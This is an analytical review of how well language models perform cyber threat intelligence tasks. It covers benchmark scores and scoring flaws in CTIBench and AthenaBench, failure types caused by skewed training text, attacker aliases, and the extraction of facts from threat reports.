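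| AthenaBench, CVE to CWE | 71.6% (GPT-5) | 71.5% | 73.6% |
| AthenaBench, severity | 85.4% (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| AthenaBench, single technique | 76.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 66.4% | 79.2% |
| AthenaBench, attribution | 39% (GPT-5) | 30% | 42% |
| AthenaBench, mitigations (F1) | 32.6% (GPT-5) | 41.4% | 59.6% |

The table leaves out CTIBench's technique-extraction task because the scoring changed. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.64 in 2024. Two years later, GPT-5.4 scored 5.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.7%, but those scores give credit only for complete sets of techniques. Even a model with a 90% chance of getting each technique right would get all seven techniques in a list right only about 48% of the time (0.9^7).

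AthenaBench grades its severity task by average error. It divides that error by 7.7, the width of the range of scores in the data, and subtracts the result from 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 88.7% therefore means that its severity scores were off by 0.87 points on average, not that 88.7% of them were right.

Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. If a model recalled a share *k* of the answers and guessed at random among four options for the rest, its expected score would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, GPT-4 recalled 61% of the CTIBench answers in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 79% in 2026. Models can often rule out an option or two, so these estimates are probably a little high.

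AthenaBench's multiple-choice questions may favour GPT-5 and Gemini Pro, two of the models in its first round of results. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people then reviewed only those that either model had answered wrongly, removing 279 as ambiguous or lacking context. Any ambiguous questions that both models answered correctly stayed in.

The best general-purpose model's score for CWE labels on CTIBench rose by only about three points in two years. This may be partly because several labels often fit the same flaw, as they do for Log4Shell. For example, one CTIBench item describes a flaw in a SonicWall product that lets a remote user get in with an "existing SSH key". The recorded label is CWE-1188, for insecure defaults, but two models answered CWE-798, for hard-coded credentials, which is also a reasonable reading of the description. AthenaBench avoids visible disagreement between labels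 by keeping only flaws with exactly one recorded label, but that label may still not be the only good answer.

Attribution scores differ much more between the two benchmarks. Alam and colleagues regard the task as a test of reasoning from incomplete evidence, but it also requires considerable recall. One AthenaBench item names three malware families, VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP and TOUGHPROGRESS, and the correct answer is APT41. A model hardly needs to reason if it remembers who used them, and will struggle otherwise. GPT-5 did much better on this task with web search, which also suggests that missing facts cause much of the difficulty. Newer models may have trained on some of the public reports behind CTIBench, which could explain part of their improvement on that benchmark.

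APT28 and Fancy Bear are two names for the same hacking group, so a fair test has to accept either. CTIBench also has a lenient score that accepts a related group. When Llama-3.3 named Transparent Tribe for a campaign by SideCopy, the answer was wrong under the strict score and right under the lenient one. Across all 50 reports, Llama-3.3's answers got 44% on the strict score and 70% on the lenient one.

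The apparent decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 on single techniques may also come from different test conditions. Alam and colleagues used GPT-5's default reasoning settings, while Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at temperature 0 with different prompts. In a separate comparison on this task, the audit found that changing only the prompt style moved one model's score by 40 percentage points, though the median change across ten models was 7 points.

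### Which number means "System Information Discovery"?

One CTIBench question asks which technique ID corresponds to System Information Discovery "in the MITRE ATT&CK framework". The options are T1425, T1426, T1427 and T1428, and the answer key lists T1426 as correct. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, all five models got it wrong. GPT-3.5 and both Llama models chose T1425, GPT-4 chose T1427 and Gemini 1.5 chose T1428.

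ATT&CK has separate catalogues for business networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems. T1426 is correct for the mobile catalogue, but in the business catalogue the technique with this name is T1082. Most analysts would expect T1082, because most security work concerns business networks. The question doesn't say which catalogue it means, and T1082 is not among the options.

A model that remembered T1082 would therefore have found no matching answer. Because the prompt required a letter, it would have had to guess among four consecutive numbers that don't indicate which techniques they refer to. The result can't distinguish a model that knows only the Enterprise number, T1082, from one that knows neither number.

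The five wrong answers are also weak evidence that the models share a gap in knowledge. Five models guessing independently among four options would all be wrong 24% of the time (0.75^5), so this would happen often in a test with 2,500 questions. The item does show that none of the five models reliably linked the name to T1426, and that they gave a specific wrong number when the format required a number.

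The question would be fair if it named the mobile catalogue. An open question requiring both the number and the catalogue would be even better, because a model would be much less likely to succeed by guessing and could get credit for answering T1082.

All five models also missed a question about which mitigation strategy aims to create an allowlist of valid input. The keyed answer, "Assume all input is malicious", doesn't describe an allowlist. It makes sense only to someone who remembers that CWE's standard advice on input validation opens with that sentence and then recommends accepting only known good input. The models all chose "Use canonicalized data", which means converting input to a standard form and doesn't describe an allowlist either.

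### Wrong keys and lost answers

Berriche and colleagues looked for faulty answer keys in eight security benchmarks with a total of 48,662 questions. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and the key had a different one. They flagged 1,140 questions, 795 of them from AthenaBench. GPT-5.4, with access to official sources, then checked 998 of these. It found that the key was wrong in 238 cases (24%) and right in 653 (65%). In the rest, it was uncertain or judged both answers wrong. Human reviewers checked a sample of 50 of these decisions and confirmed 46.

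The 24% applies only to questions selected for disagreement, so it is not the benchmarks' error rate. When these models agreed with one another against the answer key, they were wrong about two-thirds of the time, which gives a rough idea of how reliable such consensus is.

In some cases the benchmark marked correct answers as errors. The CTIBench key for CVE-2021-42141 lists a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, for a score of 9.8. The vulnerability's description mentions only denial of service, and CISA's assessment in the same database entry accordingly lists an impact on availability alone, for a score of 7.5. The models' most common answer matched CISA's, but the benchmark counted it as an error of 2.3 points.

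Faulty marking can affect scores far more than faulty answer keys. On CTIBench's CWE task, Google's Gemma-4 returned a readable CWE number for only two of 1,000 flaws, and both were correct. The original scoring program dropped unreadable answers, so it reported 100%. Counting every question gave 0.2%. With standardised prompts, settings and marking, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. Only this last figure is a useful estimate of Gemma-4's knowledge of weakness types. The 0.2% mostly measured structural correctness, which would also matter to an analyst whose software expected a bare CWE number.

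Standardising the tests moved nine of the ten models at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Differences of a few points between scores from separate publications are therefore weak evidence of which model knows more.

### Facts, concepts and procedures

The audit also found that a single dimension accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the 23 tasks. Most tasks therefore separated strong models from weak ones but revealed little about the gaps in a particular model's knowledge. In *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps with CSEBenchmark, which divides a security professional's knowledge into 345 points.

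They took the points from three public study guides, and two practitioners sorted them into types, with a more experienced expert settling disagreements:

- **Factual knowledge (121 points)** requires memory. An example is knowing what each HTTP status code means.
- **Conceptual knowledge (136 points)** requires an understanding of how something works, such as the encryption protocol SSL.
- **Procedural knowledge (88 points)** requires practice, for instance with Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic.

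By this division, knowing that T1082 means System Information Discovery is factual, and recognising path traversal in an unfamiliar product is closer to conceptual. GPT-4-Turbo wrote multiple-choice questions from material chosen for each point, and people spent 772 hours reviewing and correcting them. The final set has 11,050 questions.

GPT-4o scored highest of the 12 models, answering 85.42% of questions correctly. The models were notably weak on procedural knowledge, especially specialised tools and uncommon commands, but they also missed some basic facts and concepts. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so the overall score is now mainly of historical interest. The pattern of errors is more informative than an average score, which would not show that a larger model sometimes failed on a point that a smaller one from the same family answered correctly.

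The test measures whether a model can choose the right command from four options, not whether it can run the command and react to the result, so it doesn't establish that models can explain security but can't do it. A command can also be as arbitrary as a CVE number. In the network scanner Nmap, `-sn` looks for active machines without scanning their ports, while `-sN` scans ports with packets that have no flags set. Nobody could work out this difference from an understanding of networks. Some of the procedural gap may therefore come from models' difficulty recalling rare facts.

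The choice of sources also weakens the comparison between types of knowledge. Wang and colleagues took factual questions largely from short descriptions and encyclopedia entries, and procedural ones from manuals and tutorials. Manuals contain more obscure details, which may have made the procedural questions harder regardless of the type of knowledge. But when they supplied the missing knowledge, the models corrected up to 84% of their earlier mistakes on existing security benchmarks, which suggests that many of those mistakes came from gaps in knowledge rather than an inability to use it.

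## How skewed training text distorts security terms and judgements

Language models make some mistakes because their knowledge is uneven rather than missing. Public writing about cyber attacks repeatedly covers the same few attackers and techniques, different reports give conflicting names and facts, and old advisories stay online beside the corrected ones. A model trained on such text, or given it as evidence, may give a familiar answer even when the evidence supports a different one.

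Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, classified mistakes of this kind. They tested eight general models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and seven models specialised for security. The cases came from four benchmarks, including CTIBench, and from public sources such as the National Vulnerability Database and vendors' advisories. The 28 tasks, with roughly 900 to 4,100 cases each, required models to interpret evidence, identify attackers, predict their next steps and choose defences.

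The prompt required the models to use only the supplied evidence, never invent an identifier, and ask for more context if the evidence was insufficient. The test therefore measures the models' judgement of evidence more than their recall. GPT-5 named the right attacker in 89% of cases but linked the evidence to the right CVE in only 65%.

### Three types of failure

In a *spurious correlation*, the model treats things that appear together as if they were connected. Microsoft's monthly security bulletins often list many flaws in one product. When a threat report cited one of these flaws, PrintNightmare (CVE-2021-34527), GPT-5 inferred that attackers had exploited all the others in the same campaign.

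*Contradictory knowledge* is a failure to handle sources that disagree or have gone out of date. After the Hafnium group attacked Microsoft Exchange mail servers in 2021, some advisories stated that patching fully removed the threat, while others warned that the attackers' back doors remained after patching. A system built on the Qwen model treated the first claim as correct.

*Constrained generalisation* means that a model falls back on a familiar pattern when a case is rare or new. After criminals exploited the file-transfer product MOVEit in 2023, a model predicted the damage of a typical ransomware attack on a single victim and missed the spread to other organisations, including Zellis and the BBC.

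Many of the tasks have no single correct answer, so Meng and colleagues first needed a way to decide which answers had failed. A program scored each answer's similarity to a reference and divided the answers into bands of 5%. People labelled a few answers in each band, and software used those labels to pass or fail most of the others. People inspected less than 1.5% of the cases. On some tasks the similarity score was BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, so an accurate answer in unusual wording could have counted as a failure.

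People then drew up a list of failure types from a sample and extended it whenever a model found cases that didn't fit. The final list has 15 subtypes. Four models assigned each failure to a subtype, then voted again when given one another's labels. People settled the cases where the models disagreed or switched labels, which made up less than 1.8% of the total.

The method's distribution of labels was close to that of human annotators. For example, the method put "distributional bias", a preference for common answers in rare cases, at 23.3%, and the annotators put it at 21.8%. But similar totals don't show that the individual labels were right, because the method and the annotators could have put different cases in the same category. Three of the four labelling models were also being tested.

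The labels are even weaker evidence about causes. Meng and colleagues' example of distributional bias is a model that reports ransomware when the reference describes a banking trojan, which they attribute to the dominance of ransomware in training data. Comparing the answer with the reference can show that the model gave a wrong and familiar answer, but their procedure does not include counting ransomware reports in any model's training text. In one of their case studies, the error arose because the search software failed to index reports in Eastern European and Southeast Asian languages about attacks exploiting an Outlook flaw, CVE-2023-23397, so the model received only generic advisories.

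### Changing the irrelevant details

Meng and colleagues also tested whether models rely on details that shouldn't matter. They changed dates, industries and similar details in a case while keeping the evidence about the attack itself, then calculated

consistency = altered versions with the original answer / all altered versions

In an invented example, a model attributes an attack to APT29 in the original case and in three of five altered versions. Its consistency is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag the answer as unreliable. The method can also correct answers. It adds up the model's probabilities for each answer across the versions, giving less weight to versions where the model's confidence is low, and selects the answer with the highest total.

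Every model improved on every task, by 0.012 to 0.125 on scales from 0 to 1. Mixtral's F1 score for spotting false flags (clues planted to incriminate someone else) rose from 0.459 to 0.574. GPT-5's accuracy in naming attackers rose from 0.892 to 0.913.

Meng and colleagues' conclusion that spurious correlation was the main obstacle in the false-flag task goes further than their experiment allows. They compared the combined answer from altered versions of a case with a single answer to the unaltered case, but combining several answers can improve accuracy even without alterations. Running the unaltered case the same number of times would separate the two effects. Dates can also be real evidence, since a model should change its answer if the new date falls before the attacker's malware existed. The experiment also altered only the input, not the training text, so it can't show where a model's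 reliance on dates or industries came from.

### How far the remedies reduced failures

The remedies change both the evidence and the prompt. Before the model answers, software prioritises recent reports, limits the dominance of any one publisher or region, groups reports that agree and replaces aliases with a single name. The prompt then instructs the model to cite evidence for each claim, to consider whether a different date or industry would change its conclusion, and to lower its confidence or abstain when the evidence is thin.

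| Failure (% of cases) | General models, before | After both remedies | Security models, before | After both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer for a rare case (distributional bias) | 22.71 | 9.56 | 24.05 | 10.56 |
| New kind of attack missed | 22.26 | 7.85 | 28.26 | 11.25 |
| Conflicting reports | 25.44 | 4.15 | 18.77 | 3.45 |
| Outdated evidence | 17.53 | 2.55 | 9.66 | 1.55 |
| Shared feature mistaken for a cause | 13.60 | 3.12 | 17.67 | 4.56 |
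| Memorised shortcut | 2.92 | 0.45 | 18.14 | 5.12 |
| Conflicting names or terms | 5.72 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 0.45 |

One case can contain several failures, so the rows overlap. Before the remedies, general models had overall rates of 20.42% for spurious correlations, 35.93% for contradictory knowledge and 33.72% for constrained generalisation. The rates for security models were 11.64%, 26.35% and 31.05%. The 11.64% must be a mistake or follow a different definition, because one kind of spurious correlation, mistaking a shared feature for a cause, has a rate of 17.67% by itself.

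Filtering alone cut the general models' rate for outdated evidence to 4.25%, compared with 10.45% for the prompt alone. The prompt alone reduced distributional bias more, to 12.34%, compared with 18.45% for filtering alone. This makes sense if a model can't resolve a contradiction without better evidence but can sometimes resist a familiar answer when told to justify it. But some of the improvement may come from models abstaining.

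Security models relied on memorised shortcuts far more often than general models did. One such shortcut is blaming the same group whenever a certain piece of malware appears, even though several groups use it. Specialist training may have caused this reliance, but several of the security models are also much smaller than GPT-5, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training and size.

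### Common techniques and rare ones

Threat reports mention some attack techniques far more often than others. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) covers 2,076 sentences from such reports, in which annotators found 114 techniques. The most common technique appeared 229 times, about half appeared five times or fewer, and 27 appeared only once. A model that recognised only the common techniques could therefore get a respectable average score.

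In another collection of reports, *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), the five most frequent techniques include Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486), which is what ransomware does. That fits the banking trojan example but doesn't prove the explanation. Ransomware may be common in reports partly because it is common in attacks, in which case it is a sensible guess when the evidence is poor. The skew does harm when a model guesses ransomware despite evidence of something else.

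Accuracy seems to rise with the number of training examples. In *TechniqueRAG* (2025), only 47 of 203 techniques had more than 50 training samples. The system had high precision and recall on techniques with plentiful data but often mislabelled or omitted the rare ones. Rare techniques may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as their similarity to other techniques. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) examined 31 techniques that its best system missed in three well-known campaigns, and five of them closely resembled a technique the system had wrongly chosen. One common confusion was between Use Alternate Authentication Material (T1550) and Forge Web Credentials (T1606). Similar descriptions could cause this confusion even if both techniques were equally common.

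The best evidence that frequency itself matters comes from studies of general knowledge. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answered factual questions more accurately when the training text contained more relevant documents, and that this link was causal. They estimated that the models of that time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions about rarely mentioned facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same link between frequency and recall across languages, starting early in training. However, exposure doesn't guarantee lasting recall. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and found that the model kept forgetting facts as well as learning them.

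None of these studies changed how often a security term appeared in pretraining text and measured the effect on otherwise identical models. It is still reasonable to expect CVE numbers and attack techniques to behave like other facts.

### One group under many names

Security companies name attackers independently. One Russian espionage group is APT29 to Mandiant, Cozy Bear to CrowdStrike, Midnight Blizzard to Microsoft and Cloaked Ursa to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, according to Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game*. The Hacker News' *Threat Actor Glossary* (2025) adds Nobelium (Microsoft's earlier name), BlueBravo, Iron Hemlock and The Dukes. CyberScoop reports that CrowdStrike, Mandiant, Microsoft and Unit 42 formally recognise APT29, Cozy Bear, Midnight Blizzard and UNC2452 as the same group. UNC2452 was Mandiant's temporary label before it had identified the attacker.

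In *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025) collected 3,287 attacker names and used published alias lists to sort them into 977 clusters. Most of the confusion concerns a few groups, since 62% of the clusters contain one name and only 2% contain 15 or more. The number of names correlates at 0.92 with the number of public reports, so the most famous groups tend to have the most aliases.

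Lists of aliases also contain errors, which spread when software treats an alias of an alias as the same group. "Grizzly Steppe" was the US government's name for an operation involving both APT28 and APT29. One public source lists it as an alias of APT29, and it is also linked to APT28, so software that follows the links merges two separate groups. "Operation Daybreak" causes a similar merger because two unrelated campaigns share the name. In the largest cluster, 514 linked names imply 131,841 pairs of aliases. Removing a single doubtful link, between Dark Seoul and Bronze Edison, leaves 86,241 pairs.

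Better lists of attacker names will help only up to a point. CrowdStrike, which publishes a joint list with Microsoft, accepts that a universal naming standard may be impossible. Roa and colleagues explain that each company groups attacks using private data from its own customers. Two names may therefore refer to overlapping sets of attacks rather than exactly the same attacker.

A model might learn one fact about "Nobelium" and another about "Cozy Bear" without connecting them, although both names refer to the same group. But Meng and colleagues found conflicting names or terms in only 5.72% of the general models' cases and 1.95% of the security models' cases. Conflicting reports and outdated evidence were far more common. They argue that an attacker's infrastructure and behaviour usually identify the group whatever its name. The prompt supplied such evidence, so the problem could be worse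 when a model has to answer from memory. Famous groups appear in many reports, though, which gives models many chances to learn that their names belong together.

### Words and numbers that change meaning

Some ordinary words also have technical meanings in security. An intruder who switches off antivirus software to avoid notice is being stealthy in the everyday sense. Since version 19 of ATT&CK, however, the Stealth tactic has covered methods such as hiding files and masquerading, while disabling security software belongs to Defense Impairment (TA0112), as Elastic explains. A model that follows everyday usage would choose the wrong tactic.

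It is unclear how often models misread security terms. Meng and colleagues include such errors in their category for conflicting names and give no separate rate for them. One example is taking "privilege escalation" (gaining more rights inside a system) to mean "initial access" (getting into it).

The same release changed the technique numbers. Disabling a security tool used to be T1562.001, under the broader technique Impair Defenses (T1562). Version 19 merged both entries and T1562.006 into a new technique, T1685. MITRE's official entry, *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), dates from 14 April 2026, so a model whose training text ends before then can't have learned the new number from it. A newer model has probably still seen the old number more often, because years of reports use it.

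This problem has a mechanical solution. MITRE marks an entry as revoked when another entry replaces it, and its data files contain a "revoked-by" link to the replacement. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) uses these links to convert old numbers to a single version of the catalogue. The conversion loses detail, because nobody can tell from T1685 alone which of the three old numbers a report used. MITRE marks an entry as deprecated when it withdraws the entry without a replacement. It can later restore a deprecated entry, as it did in October 2026 with a mobile technique last seen in version 11.

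### Identifiers cut into tokens

Some tokenisers split Log4Shell's serial number, 44228, into "442" and "28", which have nothing to do with logging software, but others keep it whole. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), a small Spanish-language security model, represents CVE-2021-44228 as five tokens, one of which is "44228". Its vocabulary has only 16,384 entries, so most of the 90,000 possible five-digit serial numbers can't have their own token. Tokenisers usually build their vocabularies from frequent sequences, so a famous flaw's serial number is more likely to have its own token than an obscure one's.

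There is little evidence that splitting identifiers into several tokens causes wrong answers. The example from *VectraYX-Nano* concerns the length of the tokenised text, not the accuracy of the answers. *Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me* (2024) studied how to train on security text full of strings that aren't ordinary language, but it probed its models only with single-token words, such as "Unix", so its results don't show what happens when a term is split. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with different tokenisers and ask them for the same identifiers, which neither study did. Even if a CVE number were a single token, it would be just as arbitrary.

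Individual errors are hard to trace to a cause. In *CyberLLM-FINDS 2025* (2026), a security model described T1110, the code for Brute Force, as the use of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool. The model also answered no when asked whether T1110 was a brute-force attack. Poor tokenisation, weak training and the fame of Mimikatz could each explain these errors.

*Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) includes a small test that compares technique numbers a model had learned with numbers left out of its specialist training. After training, the model correctly identified T1558.003 as Kerberoasting, an attack on Kerberos login tickets. It got all three of the left-out numbers wrong, even though two of the prompts contained the correct entry. It identified T1001.001, Junk Data, as Protocol or Service Impersonation, but named the correct parent technique, Data Obfuscation. The model had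 therefore got some information from the digits before the dot, probably because other entries in its training shared them. With the correct entry for T1027.002, Software Packing, in the prompt, it again named the right parent technique but called the sub-technique ClickOnce, so failure to recall the number can't fully explain the errors.

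## Extracting facts from published threat reports

Security companies publish long reports on the attacks they investigate, and analysts copy facts from them into databases, such as who attacked, which flaws they exploited and which indicators to look for. When a model does this work, the report is in its prompt, so it doesn't have to remember the attack. Its errors are mostly failures of factual consistency. It leaves out something the report states or adds something the report doesn't support. (Raw logs are a different problem, because nobody has interpreted the evidence yet.)

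### A test on 350 full reports

In 2025, three researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports about attacks by 86 hacking groups between 2008 and 2020. Some came from security companies and others from enthusiasts' blogs. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569. The models had to extract four kinds of fact: the attacking group, the campaign (the group plus the date its attacks began), the CVE numbers of the flaws the group exploited, and its attack methods.

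The researchers tried three set-ups. In the zero-shot set-up, the prompt contained only instructions and the report. In the few-shot set-up, it also contained worked examples. For the third, they fine-tuned each model, which means that they continued its training on reports paired with correct answers. They reserved 70% of the reports for examples and training, which left about 105 for testing. These are the F1 scores, in the order GPT-4o / Gemini / Mistral:

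| Fact | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 0.87 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 0.80 / 0.68 |
| Campaign | 0.72 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.61 / 0.58 |
| Exploited CVEs | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.70 / 0.71 / 0.70 |
| Attack methods | 0.62 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.87 / 0.67 |

Campaigns were harder to identify than groups because the model also needed the start date. If a campaign counts as correct only when both the group and the date are right, GPT-4o got the date right in about 83% of the reports where it had the right group (0.72/0.87). Reports often contain several dates, such as when investigators found the malware and when they published, and only one of them is the campaign's start date.

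With no examples, the models found 87–90% of the exploited CVEs, but 28–33% of the numbers they listed were not in the answer key. Deciding which of the flaws in a report the group used is probably harder than copying CVE numbers from the page, although the scores don't show how many of the wrong numbers were in the report and how many the models made up.

In a second task, the researchers gave the models only a group's name and a short description, then asked which CVEs the group had exploited. Recall fell to between 6% and 17%, which shows how much the supplied text helps. The tasks aren't perfectly comparable, since the second covers a group's whole history, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main explanation.

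The researchers concluded that neither examples nor fine-tuning helped much and that the models were too unreliable for real threat-intelligence work. The results in the table are more mixed. Examples raised every model's score by three to six points for CVEs but lowered it by three to seven points for groups. With about 105 test reports, the choice of reports could easily move a score of 0.85 by three or four points, so the smaller changes are weak evidence of a real effect.

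The fine-tuning results have a more serious problem. GPT-4o and Mistral have identical F1 scores for all four kinds of fact after fine-tuning, though they differed on all four before it. They also match on every item in the second task. Two models from different companies are unlikely to get the same scores by chance, and a copying error seems more likely. That leaves the results for Gemini, whose score fell for three kinds of fact and rose from 0.71 to 0.87 for attack methods.

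### Why a whole report is harder than a passage

Many earlier tests gave the model one sentence that described one action, such as an attacker running a script from the command line. In a full report, the name of the group, the date of the attack and the flaw it exploited may be pages apart, and the model has to connect them. The report may also describe older attacks, other groups and unrelated flaws, so the model could extract something that is in the text but doesn't answer the question.

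The 2025 test didn't present the same facts in short and long form, so it can't show how much length matters. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts, allows a better comparison. The analysts first triage articles, deciding which contain enough about an incident to be worth pursuing. Four models triaged 488 articles, once from a short description and once from the full text.

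The published scores imply that the experts accepted 99 of the articles. GPT-4o accepted about 273 articles when it read the descriptions, including 98 of the 99. It accepted about 326 when it read the full texts, including all 99. With the full texts, it therefore found one more article that the experts had accepted, but also let in about 52 more that they had not. The other three models also became less precise with the full text. But the models' priority scores for accepted articles matched the experts' in 55–60% of cases whichever version they read.

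Chen and colleagues regard the low precision as a weakness, since GPT-4o's was only 36% even with the short descriptions. An analyst might mind it less, because GPT-4o would have removed about 215 of the 488 articles they had to read, only one of which mattered.

Longer reports can also make the task easier. *Beyond Single Reports* found that automated methods extracted attack techniques better from long, technical reports than from short ones, even though the long ones were harder to read. One paragraph may clarify another, and sentences taken out of a report lose that context. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, for example, a model failed to label a sentence as phishing when it said only that delivery was probably by email. Irrelevant material seems to hinder extraction more than length does.

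### Do the 2026 studies support the verdict?

After triage, Microsoft's analysts search for more sources and then draft a report. For the drafting stage, Chen and colleagues had experts mark 1,310 indicators and 1,565 ATT&CK labels in the articles. They tested GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o's precision was 82% for indicators but 28% for techniques, and its recall for techniques was 23%. Precision was higher with o3-mini (85% for indicators and 35% for techniques), but recall for techniques was 18%, so its F1 for techniques was slightly lower than GPT-4o's (0.23 against 0.25). It also took about six times as long. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's precision for indicators to 88% but lowered its precision for techniques to 24%.

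A model can usually copy an indicator directly from a report, but to identify a technique it has to interpret what the attacker did. Copying can still produce errors. In one article, a model reported the identifier of a commit (a saved version of some source code) as the hash of a malicious file. Both can be strings of 40 hexadecimal digits, so the format was valid, and the model had copied the string correctly. But a defender who searched for a file with that hash would have found nothing.

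The models also wrote short accounts of each incident, which an LLM judge scored from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues adjusted the judge's instructions until it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time on about 100 articles. GPT-4o averaged 3.5 for accuracy when explaining how an attack happened but only 1.5 when describing the attacker. Describing a hacking group requires background that the article may not contain, so this task partly tests the model's memory.

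The open-model study tests labelling on its own. The researchers asked seven models, with 8 to 236 billion parameters, to label 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports, choosing from a list of 211 techniques. Of these sentences, 795 described no technique, and 40% of the rest described more than one. Without added definitions, DeepSeek-V2.5 had the best F1, at 0.22. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.32 when software added the five most relevant ATT&CK definitions to the prompt.

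Many errors came from matching words instead of meaning. In one sentence, an attacker "staged" ransomware on each machine, meaning he copied it there. Gemma 3 27B labelled this Data Staged, the technique of gathering stolen data in one place before sending it out. The correct label was Ingress Tool Transfer.

Some of the difficulty lies in the labels, because a model can't score close to 1 on a test where trained people often disagree about the answers. Two annotators worked through six rounds of labelling and checking, and their average agreement was 0.68, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was below 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques.

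*Beyond Single Reports* instead combines reports on the same incident. It covers 90 reports on three incidents: Log4Shell, the SolarWinds attack (in which spies hid malicious code in a software update) and the back door planted in the XZ Utils compression library. The study applied 29 extraction methods to each report, including rule-based programs, trained classifiers and eight set-ups of Llama 3.1 8B. It then pooled the techniques found in any of the reports on an incident. If one report yields T1078 and T1027 and another yields T1027 and T1195, the pooled list has three techniques.

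Pooling results across reports raised F1 by about 26%, because it gives a method more chances to find each technique. If a method has a 40% chance of finding a given technique in any one report, it has a 92% chance of finding it at least once in five independent reports (1 − 0.6^5). False techniques also accumulate, because pooling never removes anything, and most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports. The best F1 was 0.79 for SolarWinds and 0.55 for XZ Utils. The errors also affect advice about defences. When the researchers looked up the defences recommended against each technique, the best method covered 77% of those that the campaigns called for.

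A comparison of all these results shows how much the score depends on the task:

| Text | What to extract | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full report | Attacking group | GPT-4o | F1 0.87 |
| One full report | Attack methods, at most four per campaign | GPT-4o | F1 0.62 |
| One article | Indicators | GPT-4o | Precision 0.82 |
| One article | ATT&CK techniques | GPT-4o | F1 0.25 |
| One sentence | Any of 211 techniques | Best of seven open models | F1 0.22 |
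| 21 reports on SolarWinds | Techniques in the whole campaign | Best of 29 methods | F1 0.79 |
| 28 reports on XZ Utils | Techniques in the whole campaign | Best of 29 methods | F1 0.55 |

The first four rows are all for GPT-4o, so the drop from 0.87 to 0.25 comes mostly from the task. The 24-point gap between SolarWinds and XZ Utils also comes from the task, since the same 29 methods processed both sets of reports. Published F1 scores for technique extraction by older programs range from 0.79 to 0.97, but according to the open-model study, those programs chose from only the 50 most common techniques, were trained on ATT&CK's own descriptions and were scored per report instead of per sentence.

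Average F1 on the same sentences also varied by model, from 0.02 for GPT-OSS 20B to 0.20 for DeepSeek-V2.5. Larger models generally did better, but GPT-OSS 20B scored below even Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 0.09. GPT-OSS 20B found at most 4% of the techniques under any setting, which may be due as much to trouble with the answer format as to a lack of knowledge. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 made almost no difference for any model.

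Models from 2024 and 2025 can therefore fairly be called "unreliable" at assigning ATT&CK techniques without supervision. That description doesn't fit naming the attacker or copying indicators, where models of the same generation were right more than 80% of the time and an analyst can check the answer against the page. None of these 2026 studies tested a leading 2026 model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79% on AthenaBench, which suggests that newer models are better at choosing techniques, but that test used short scenarios with one correct answer each.

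### What an average hides

The 2025 test also measured how consistent the models' answers were. Each model received every prompt ten times, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed, and precision, recall and F1 were calculated for each run. Bootstrapping then gave an interval for each score. Ten scores were drawn at random from the ten runs, with repeats allowed, and averaged. This was repeated many times, and the interval is the range of the resulting averages. For extraction from reports, no interval was wider than 0.03. For questions answered from memory, the widest was 0.06, for Gemini's recall of CVEs (0.19 to 0.25).

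An interval of zero width doesn't prove that a model gives the same output every time, though the researchers treated it as proof. Suppose a model names the right group in 80 of 100 reports on Monday and in 80 of 100 on Tuesday. If its 20 errors fall on different reports each day, 40 answers have switched between right and wrong, and the model was right both times on only 60 reports, yet its score is still 80%. A narrow interval shows that the average is stable, but it is of little use for predicting the answer an analyst will get for one report.

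The intervals also don't cover all the variation in the averages. GPT-4o's few-shot score for campaigns is 0.72 in the main results, but its interval from the ten runs is 0.69 to 0.70. Something other than random variation between those runs must explain the difference, perhaps the selection of reports.

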